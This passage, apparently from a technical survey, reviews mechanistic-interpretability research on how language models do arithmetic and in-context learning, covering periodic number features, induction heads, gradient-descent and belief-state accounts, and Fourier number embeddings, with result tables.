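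All-for-One worked less well in other settings. On two-number problems in Llama 3 8B, it kept 85% of the correct answers in addition, 99% in subtraction, 89% in division and 71% in multiplication. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, information about the numbers had to start moving earlier and needed seven or eight layers to reach the last token. Even then, the reduced models kept only 62% and 65% of correct additions.

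It also handled questions such as "What is the sum of 42 and 20?" but kept at most 2% of correct answers on word problems and Python code. Naganna and colleagues found that the same late neurons write the answer in all these formats, so the missing part is probably in the earlier layers, which have to extract the numbers to add from the text.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, re-examined ten components of this circuit. They found backup heads, and components whose outputs pointed to the right answer even though changing those components had little effect. They then asked AI agents to explain all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it treated being able to read the answer from a component's output as evidence that the component mattered.

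### One number code for text and images

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) maps the important connections in five models, including three sizes of Qwen3. The models used similar connections for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different ones when they only had to spell out the expression. This is evidence that the two notations share a circuit, but not that they share an algorithm, because a map of connections does not show what the connections compute.

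Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared the number codes directly. They gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the text. For each combination of operation and format, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. When they replaced one problem's activity along these directions with another's, the model gave the other problem's full answer in 69–86% of cases.

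Directions that worked for addition recovered 77% of the effect on subtraction, and vice versa, when the format stayed the same. When the operation stayed the same but the format changed between text and images, they recovered only 53%. Rotating and rescaling one format's directions to match the other's raised this to 91%. Gemma therefore arranges numbers in the same way for both formats, but along different directions.

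Nine of the 22 directions control the digit that the model is about to write. The other 13 have no direct effect on the digit scores, but they affect the digit after that one. If two problems have the answers 52 and 57, swapping only these 13 directions leaves the first digit as 5 and should change the second from 2 to 7. The second digit changed as intended in 77.6% of these tests. Ministral 3 14B (2025) gave similar results.

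Juan and colleagues conclude that the model computes the whole answer before it starts writing. However, a model that looked only one column ahead would produce the same result on two-digit answers. Repeating the test with four-digit answers would show how much of a longer number the model computes in advance.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B matters most for the circle account. In Gemma, the last digits of answers form a visible circle from about layer 35, but the 11 directions that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama. Steering along Fourier features made the intended number the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% of the time in Gemma, which is close to chance.

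The Fourier features also matter in Gemma, because the other 11 directions recovered just 7% on their own and the full effect needed both sets. Part of the difference may come from tokenization. Llama outputs whole numbers, so a wave of period 10 can directly raise the score of every answer with the right last digit. Gemma has to output the first digit before the last one.

### Multiplication

In GPT-J, the helix worked less well for multiplication and division than for addition. In Gemma 4 12B, Juan and colleagues could read a product's approximate size before its exact value. But swapping the code for the product had weaker effects, spread over more layers, than the equivalent swap did for addition.

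Bolton and colleagues looked for similar patterns in the mistakes five small models made on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The table shows each model's accuracy and how often a wrong tens digit was still correctly odd or even, which would happen about 44% of the time by chance.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
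|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Wen and colleagues' account of noisy carries does not explain these errors. It fitted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a flat line did. A carry that is wrong by one switches a digit between odd and even, so such carries can't cause most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits. They may matter more in the two highest columns, where 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

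A feature with period 20 is one possible explanation. A number's remainder modulo 20 determines its last digit and whether its tens digit is odd or even. The model could find this remainder without knowing the whole product. For 27 × 38, it could multiply the two numbers' remainders, 7 and 18, to get 126, which leaves 6 when divided by 20. The full product, 1,026, also leaves 6. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so whether Qwen has such a feature is unknown. Having one would not guarantee accuracy, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right even though its parity pattern was weaker.

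### Which models have researchers opened up?

The table lists the main models in which researchers have changed internal activity to study arithmetic or calendar questions.

| Model | Year | Parameters | What researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Slow and fast waves, after fine-tuning on sums |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | The helix for a number |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2023 | 6.9 billion | Heuristic neurons |
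| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | Circles of weekdays and months |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Heuristic neurons, digit groups and decimal circles |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | Digit groups |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | Not public | Size and last-digit paths |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | A direction for carries |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2025 | 14 billion | The code for the answer |
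| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 12 billion | The code for the answer |

The largest of these models with a known size is Llama 3 70B, and most of the detailed work used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers have read number embeddings from the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but those embeddings don't show how the model adds. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only evidence is their answers.

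Newer models are often trained to write out intermediate steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that eight frontier models depend heavily on long written reasoning to calculate. Some can also use code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program to find the sum.

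Gemma 4 12B can reason in writing, but Juan and colleagues turned this off. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) examines written-out solutions and lists attention heads involved in them, but such a list does not explain how a model adds. When a model writes out steps such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it only has to solve one small sum at a time, which it could do with circles, heuristic neurons or a memorised table. It is unknown which of these methods reasoning-trained models use.

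## Have other algorithms from small networks appeared in large models?

Researchers have looked in pretrained language models for algorithms besides modular addition that were first worked out in small networks. Induction heads, which copy repeated text, appear in both. There is little evidence that pretrained models learn from a prompt by gradient descent, as some small transformers seem to. Researchers still disagree about whether pretrained models track the hidden states of the process that produced a sequence.

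### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights how two-layer transformers without MLP layers continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursleys" twice, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has just reached the second "urs". Two attention heads work together to predict "leys":

1. At every position, a head in the first layer copies in information about the previous token. The vector at the first "leys" now records that "urs" came before it.
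2. At the second "urs", a head in the second layer compares the current token with these records. The record at the first "leys" matches, so the head attends there and raises the score of "leys".

The head in the second layer is the induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it does not depend on a memorised table of common pairs.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. By in-context learning, they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which they measure as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 language models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and rated six lines of evidence for their proposal.

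| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some heads also do more abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The weights show how the heads work | Weak | – | – |
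| Small and large models give similar measurements | – | – | Analogy only |

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each position's key, which attention heads match against, could include information from the previous token. This removed the need for the first of the two heads that induction normally requires, and one-layer models then learned from context too.

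Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly that these heads form at about the time in-context learning improves, along with examples of what individual heads do. One head that copies random sequences also matched words across English, French and German sentences. Another categorised lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", placing about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

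Other researchers have since removed induction heads from pretrained models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while removing random heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but the heads do not work alone. Removing the MLP in the same layer as the best head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

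### Copying is not the same as learning a task

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words with their translations, and the model must complete the next one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that blocking induction heads' attention pattern hurts few-shot learning in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) traced much of this effect to a different kind of head.

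They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The two kinds rarely overlap, but heads that score high as one kind tend to score fairly high as the other. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

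To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did much more damage, and the gap widened with model size. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three other models.

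Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. But strong copying does not seem necessary. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that cut copying accuracy by 66%, and more abstract in-context learning still emerged.

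Copying itself satisfies three of the four claims about matching: pretrained models have the characteristic attention pattern, they depend on it, and the heads perform the same operation on arbitrary tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found related heads that copy whole words rather than individual tokens. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

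The claim about implementation and training has only partial support. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also uses a different mechanism, in which one head passes on the position of an earlier copy of the current token and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The training history matches better. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that induction heads form early in models of any size with at least two layers, although it is unclear why language data produces them.

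### Gradient descent inside a prompt

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the prediction that one such step would give, even though a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input x. A linear model predicts Wx. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, gives

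W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so the prediction for the new input is

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

Attention can compute this sum directly. The attention weight is xᵢ · x, the match between an example and the new input, and the head copies yᵢ. The layer has to be linear, so it leaves out the softmax, which makes attention weights positive and scales them to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the prompt contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with their answers, 2 and 3. For the new input (4, 1), the attention weights are 4 and 1. With η = 2 and N = 2, the prediction is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11, which is correct. Less convenient examples would need more steps.

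Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single linear attention layers on random problems of this kind, with ten examples each. The trained layers had the same error as one step of gradient descent. Their weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't change the output. So in this simple case, there is evidence that the layers implement gradient descent as well as matching its error.

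It is less clear which algorithm deeper networks use. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on regression use a second-order method, a faster kind of optimisation, rather than gradient descent.

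### Do pretrained models do it too?

In 2023, Damai Dai and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt change a pretrained model's activity much as fine-tuning on those examples does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found two problems with the comparison.

One problem was the similarity score. It was computed by rescaling the activity before and after each change to the same length and then subtracting, which left part of the original activity in both differences. Deutch and colleagues calculated that even two unrelated random changes could score 0.25. The other problem was the lack of a good baseline. With the score corrected, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters got 0.05 on one sentiment task, while an untrained copy got 0.09. An untrained model cannot learn from a prompt, so the trained model's score is not evidence that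 it learns by gradient descent. On a second measure, which compares attention weights, the trained model did better than the untrained copy on some tasks but not on others.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent changes each layer using information from later layers, which a model reading a prompt cannot do. They designed a variant that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction. It raised the average corrected score from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

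Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B (2023). Some of their arguments are better than others:

- **Sparse weights:** The construction uses key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's are much denser. This is weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues require only certain products of the matrices to match, and dense matrices can have the same product.
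- **Order:** Ordinary gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but it changed LLaMA's predictions. This rules out an exact equivalence. A model that gave some positions more weight could still take an approximate gradient step.
- **Behaviour:** Learning from the prompt and fine-tuning on the same examples favoured different tokens. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy at sorting news by topic was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

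The behavioural evidence makes it unlikely that a prompt acts like ordinary fine-tuning. It is less informative about von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that the model trains a small linear model represented in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning selected parts of LLaMA, but they could not test every part and left the question open. For pretrained models on language tasks, none of the four claims about matching has good support.

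### Beliefs about hidden states

A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer cannot see and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. To predict the next token as well as possible, the observer has to keep track of how probable each state is. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B. State A produces the token F 90% of the time and Q otherwise, while B does the reverse. After each token, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state. Starting from even odds, an F raises the probability of A to 90%, which drops to 82% after accounting for a possible switch before the next token. If the next token is Q, the probability of A falls to 34%. If Q had been the first token, the probability would have been 10%, so the belief about the current state depends on earlier tokens as well as the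 last one.

With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs can form an intricate fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) showed that small transformers trained on such a process contain this fractal, which a linear map from the residual stream closely reproduced. Theory had predicted the fractal in advance, but not the circles in modular addition. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explained how attention heads in small transformers approximate the belief updates.

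*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same shapes in six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The prompts were sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most newly invented. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model, while R² was very low for shuffled beliefs.

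A probe might succeed only because the model represents the next token's probabilities, which depend on the belief. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief better than the true next-token probabilities did. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the models' predictions moved toward those the new belief implies, but not when the inserted belief was random. It is unclear whether information beyond the next-token probabilities affects later predictions.

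Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, interpret similar experiments differently. They compared several candidate algorithms in Qwen3-1.7B by patching in the quantities each would compute. The most effective quantities came from a simpler predictor, which uses the prompt to fit a rule that depends only on the last few tokens. They conclude that language models approximate the best prediction without performing full belief updates. In OLMo 2 1B, they could read the belief accurately, but even replacing the whole activation did not change the output as predicted.

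The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Balcells and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. When older letters quickly stop mattering, a belief based on the last few is nearly the same as one based on the whole sequence. Changing one older letter that should affect the belief, while keeping the recent ones fixed, would distinguish the two accounts.

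Dai and colleagues could also read the short-window predictor's fitted weights from the model. This somewhat supports the idea that a model fits a small predictor inside its activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses gradient descent, because other fitting methods would produce similar weights.

Pretrained models therefore form the claimed representation on artificial sequences, and there is good but incomplete evidence that they use it. Researchers disagree about whether these models perform the same operation as the small networks, and no one has traced the small networks' attention-head updates in a pretrained model.

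### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

The hidden states of ordinary text are unknown, so researchers cannot compute the correct beliefs to compare with a model's activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. None of three random groups passed this test.

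Only one of the five also gave a good result when Levinson steered the model. That one seemed to track grammatical person, but its score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. The evaluator also could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided the problem of unknown states by adding a known one to the text. Jerpelea steered Gemma 2 2B along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote ordinary documents. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the steering switched only between neighbours. A new 110-million-parameter model trained on these documents identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

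The new model also placed the eight states on a ring. The first plot was misleading because activations just after a switch still contained traces of the neighbouring state. When only text from before the first switch was used, the ring no longer appeared in the two main components. A direct search still found it, and the true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives. In a control model trained on text where any state could follow any other, that order did not fit unusually well.

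### Why copying carried over

Induction heads were found in small networks that were themselves language models. Names and phrases often recur in text, so copying them lowers the loss in both a two-layer model and a much larger one. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on pairs of vectors that follow a linear rule, which ordinary text does not contain. Keeping track of hidden states, such as who is speaking, does help a model predict text, but these states are much harder to identify than a repeated name. Text also contains sums, and periodic features help a model get their last digits right, so addition is closer to copying than to regression in its usefulness for predicting text.

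Copying is also easy to test, because a random sequence repeated once shows whether a head copies, regardless of the model's training data. The early score used to test for gradient descent was so loose that an untrained model could score as well as a trained one. Some of the difference between the cases may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

Even when an algorithm helps predict text, a larger model may come to rely on a different one. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning. In larger models, induction heads contribute little to few-shot learning, which studying the smallest model alone would not have shown.

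## How far did the small-network findings guide the discoveries?

The proposal that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm came directly from work on toy networks. Researchers would probably have found periodic number features without that work, because methods that don't look for waves also led to them. The toy-network work also suggested that language models answer calendar questions by modular addition. This was wrong for Llama 3.1 8B, but testing it was still useful.

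### What each study took from toy networks

In their 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues call it "natural" to apply a Fourier transform to each layer's scores for possible answers. They say the few strong frequencies agree with Nanda and colleagues' findings, and they present their own result as an extension to a task without wrap-around. They probably had the toy results in mind from the start, since first author Tianyi Zhou also co-wrote a 2024 paper on Fourier circuits in networks that learn modular arithmetic.

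Kantamneni and Tegmark drew more on the toy work. They write that Nanda and colleagues inspired the Clock they proposed for GPT-J, and its main steps are the same as in the toy network. They also looked for neurons whose input varies with a + b, the quantity that had revealed the Clock in the toy network. But they found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's own spectrum, and they took the idea of patching in a fitted shape from Engels and colleagues.

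The same people also worked on both kinds of network. Max Tegmark co-wrote two papers on toy networks, *The Clock and the Pizza* and the 2022 paper that found circles, and two on pretrained language models, the study of weekday circles and the helix paper. In a post about the helix, Subhash Kantamneni wrote that GPT-J uses "roughly the same algorithm" as a one-layer transformer, and hoped that understanding small models would help with larger ones.

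Engels and colleagues set out to connect research on circles in toy networks with research on single-direction features in language models, which they considered mostly separate. They already had hints from language models, including a 2023 finding by Yedidia that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix. Their autoencoder search did not require features to be circular. The toy work's influence is clearer in their next step, when they tested the circles on modular addition and suggested the Clock or Pizza as the method.

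### Would researchers have found these things anyway?

Other studies had different starting points. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, Levy and Geva began with the digits that models get wrong, and Ameisen and colleagues traced features through attribution graphs. The table gives a judgement for each main finding.

| Finding | Likely without toy networks? | Reason | Confidence |
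|---|---|---|---|
| Number features with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Yes | Gould and colleagues had found last-digit directions with an autoencoder | Fairly high |
| Circles of months | Yes | A plot of the months' word vectors shows one | High |
| Digit circles | Probably | The errors pointed to digits, though not to a circular layout | Low |
| The number helix | Probably | It combines waves and a line that others had reported | Moderate |
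| The Clock proposal for GPT-J | No | The authors name the toy network as their inspiration | High |
| Decimal sums in month questions | Probably, but later | Patching between tasks needs no theory of circles | Moderate |
| Heuristic neurons | Yes | Patching neurons needs no theory of addition | High |
| Size and digit paths in Haiku | Yes | Attribution graphs don't assume a particular number code | High |

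Authors' statements are better evidence that earlier work influenced them than that it did not. Researchers can absorb an idea without citing it, or cite earlier work only to give context for a result they reached another way. The best evidence that a finding did not depend on toy networks is that someone reached it with a method that did not need them.

The Fourier transform is a general tool. Fu and colleagues point out that computer vision researchers had long used Fourier features to describe how networks detect edges. Someone who noticed that numbers ten apart have similar embeddings could have tried a Fourier transform without knowing about modular addition.

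### A wrong hypothesis that was worth testing

*Arithmetic in the Wild* calls modular addition a "natural hypothesis" for month questions, given the toy results and the circle of months. Llama 3.1 8B could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, which was already a reason for doubt. But a model might handle months with a method that it cannot apply to bare numbers.

The hypothesis was useful because its predictions could fail. It predicted that a 12-month circle would appear where the model combines the month and the offset, and that totals of 9 and 21 would be the same point on that circle. The tests supported neither prediction. They would not have ruled out a vaguer hypothesis, such as "the model uses its circle of months", because Llama does use a circular code for the input month.

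The toy result was also partly right, since Llama does use periodic features to add the month and the offset, although their periods are decimal. Researchers who expected no periodic features might have found that the model computes the sum, 14, before converting it to February, without learning how the model represents 14.

### Did looking for circles bias the results?

Kantamneni and Tegmark's expectation of regular periods affected some of their choices. They analysed 360 numbers partly because 360 has many divisors, which makes periodic patterns easier to see, and they chose period 100 partly because of the decimal system. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, which they chose for its simpler MLP layers. The Clock account fits GPT-J better than it fits Llama.

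Engels and colleagues could check their candidate features with automatic tests or by looking at plots for known shapes, and they give circles as the example. In GPT-2, eight other groups of features scored higher than the weekday group on the automatic tests. The paper's opening figure shows only the circles of weekdays, months and years. These circles are real, but readers could easily overestimate how typical they are of the model's features.

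For plain addition, *Arithmetic in the Wild* later trained probes for every whole-number period up to 150, and the periods it could reliably recover were all decimal, so it is unlikely that researchers found decimal periods only because they looked for them. A search over periods still can't reveal structure that isn't periodic, such as Haiku's features for numbers that start with 9.

Looking for heuristics creates the opposite bias. The program that Nikankin and colleagues used had no label for angles, so it could have labelled every neuron in a working Clock circuit without identifying the algorithm. Expectations probably influenced which parts of the computation each group described more than they caused either group to describe parts that don't exist.

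### Building the waves into a model

Researchers have also used periodic features to design number embeddings. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced learned embeddings with a formula, citing the periodic features in pretrained models as their inspiration. Four of the five had also written the 2024 paper on GPT-2-XL.

FoNE (Fourier Number Embedding) gives each number a single token. Its embedding contains a cosine and a sine for each period, and the periods are powers of ten. Zhou and colleagues use 41.7 as an example:

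| Period | Remainder of 41.7 | Angle | Cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 61.2° | 0.48, 0.88 |
| 100 | 41.7 | 150.1° | −0.87, 0.50 |

As in pretrained models, the shorter periods distinguish close values such as 41.7 and 41.8. For each digit of its answer, the model takes two values from its final activation and picks the digit whose position is closest to them. This method represents 12345.6789 as one token, while GPT-4 uses five and Llama 2 uses ten.

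FoNE does not copy the code of pretrained models exactly. The example leaves out periods 2 and 5 because, in principle, they add nothing once a model has a precise angle at period 10. FoNE's longer periods let it represent numbers with more than three digits, the most that fit in one ordinary token.

Zhou and colleagues trained models with the Llama 3.2 1B architecture from scratch. A model with FoNE needed 64 times less data to reach 99% accuracy than one with ordinary embeddings. With FoNE, accuracy was 100% on whole-number sums of up to six digits and 98.4% on sums of up to 50 digits. They also report accuracies of 32.8% for Llama 3.1 405B and 39.6% for DeepSeek R1 on sums of up to 50 digits, but this comparison is weak evidence about the embedding because neither of those models was trained specifically to add.

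The design suits addition better than other operations. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* agrees that FoNE turns addition into a simple operation on each circle, but judges the code unsuitable by the paper's requirements. Multiplication is harder because multiplying a number by 7 multiplies its angle by 7. The new cosine is a polynomial of degree 7 in the old one, whereas adding two angles only takes products of two coordinates.

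Other researchers have built similar codes. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026), Hwang, Bae and Lee use a cosine and a sine for each prime number, so that a network learning modular arithmetic can select the primes it needs, such as 3 and 5 for arithmetic modulo 15. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* uses powers of ten from a thousandth to a trillion.

These designs show that periodic codes are useful, but they are weak evidence that toy networks were needed to invent them. A 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues cites a 2020 study in which well-chosen Fourier features improved networks on a computer vision task. An engineer could have tried the same idea on numbers without studying toy networks.

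### Training Llama toward cleaner circles

In November 2026, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested whether improving the circles inside Llama 3.1 8B would improve its answers. It used month questions with offsets of up to 95 months. Llama answered every question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all questions.

They added a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to the MLP in layer 4 and froze the rest of the model. They trained the adapter to bring the month and the offset closer to their target positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 in layer 18, and never trained it to produce the right month. June, for example, is month 6, so its target on the circle of period 5 is 72° from the position for zero.

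For each circle, the training loss was

L = (1/n) Σ ‖mᵥ − tᵥ‖² / r² + 0.3 (s/s₀ − 1.25)²

Here mᵥ is the average position of prompts with value v, tᵥ is its target, n is the number of values, and r² measures how widely the original averages were spread. The second term pushes s, the current scatter of individual prompts around their averages, toward 25% above the original scatter s₀.

The adapter was trained on sums up to 24. The table compares it with an adapter of the same size, in the same layer, that was trained on the correct answers in the ordinary way.

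| Sum of month and offset | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–24 (used in training) | 79.0% | 100% | 96.8% |
| 25–48 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| 49–96 | 27.4% | 30.7% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 54.3% | 73.3% |

The large gap on the highest sums depends partly on the settings. The best adapter trained on answers, which was larger and in a different layer, reached 71.9% overall. When the researchers chose the settings for each method using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods averaged 62.8%. These results suggest that training on circles worked about as well as training on answers.

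The researchers also tried other targets for the same adapter:

| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled positions on the right circles | 10.2% |
| Circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| The month and offset as plain values | 45.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 61.9% |
| Period 2 only | 63.0% |
| Ideal circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 | 73.3% |

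The first two results show that the positions and planes matter. But a line gave most of the improvement, and so did period 2, which records only whether a number is odd or even. The ideal circles therefore account for only part of the improvement.

Cleaner circles alone also did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers copied the trained model's positions on these circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the trained model's values along the 16 directions that had changed most raised it to 68.9%. Those directions mainly carried information about the sum. Replacing their values with the average for all prompts with the same sum still gave 60.5% accuracy, while using the average for prompts with the same offset gave 22.2%. Training on the circles for the month and the offset seems to have improved how the model represents their sum.

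The second experiment used the line-breaking task from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a model must track the number of characters in the current line. Llama also represents this count along a helix-like curve. The researchers trained an adapter to bring the curve closer to an ideal helix, again without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary training cut it to 4.6 while producing a less ideal helix. An ideal helix explained 73% of the variation in how the model represented the count after ordinary training, compared with 93% after training on the helix.
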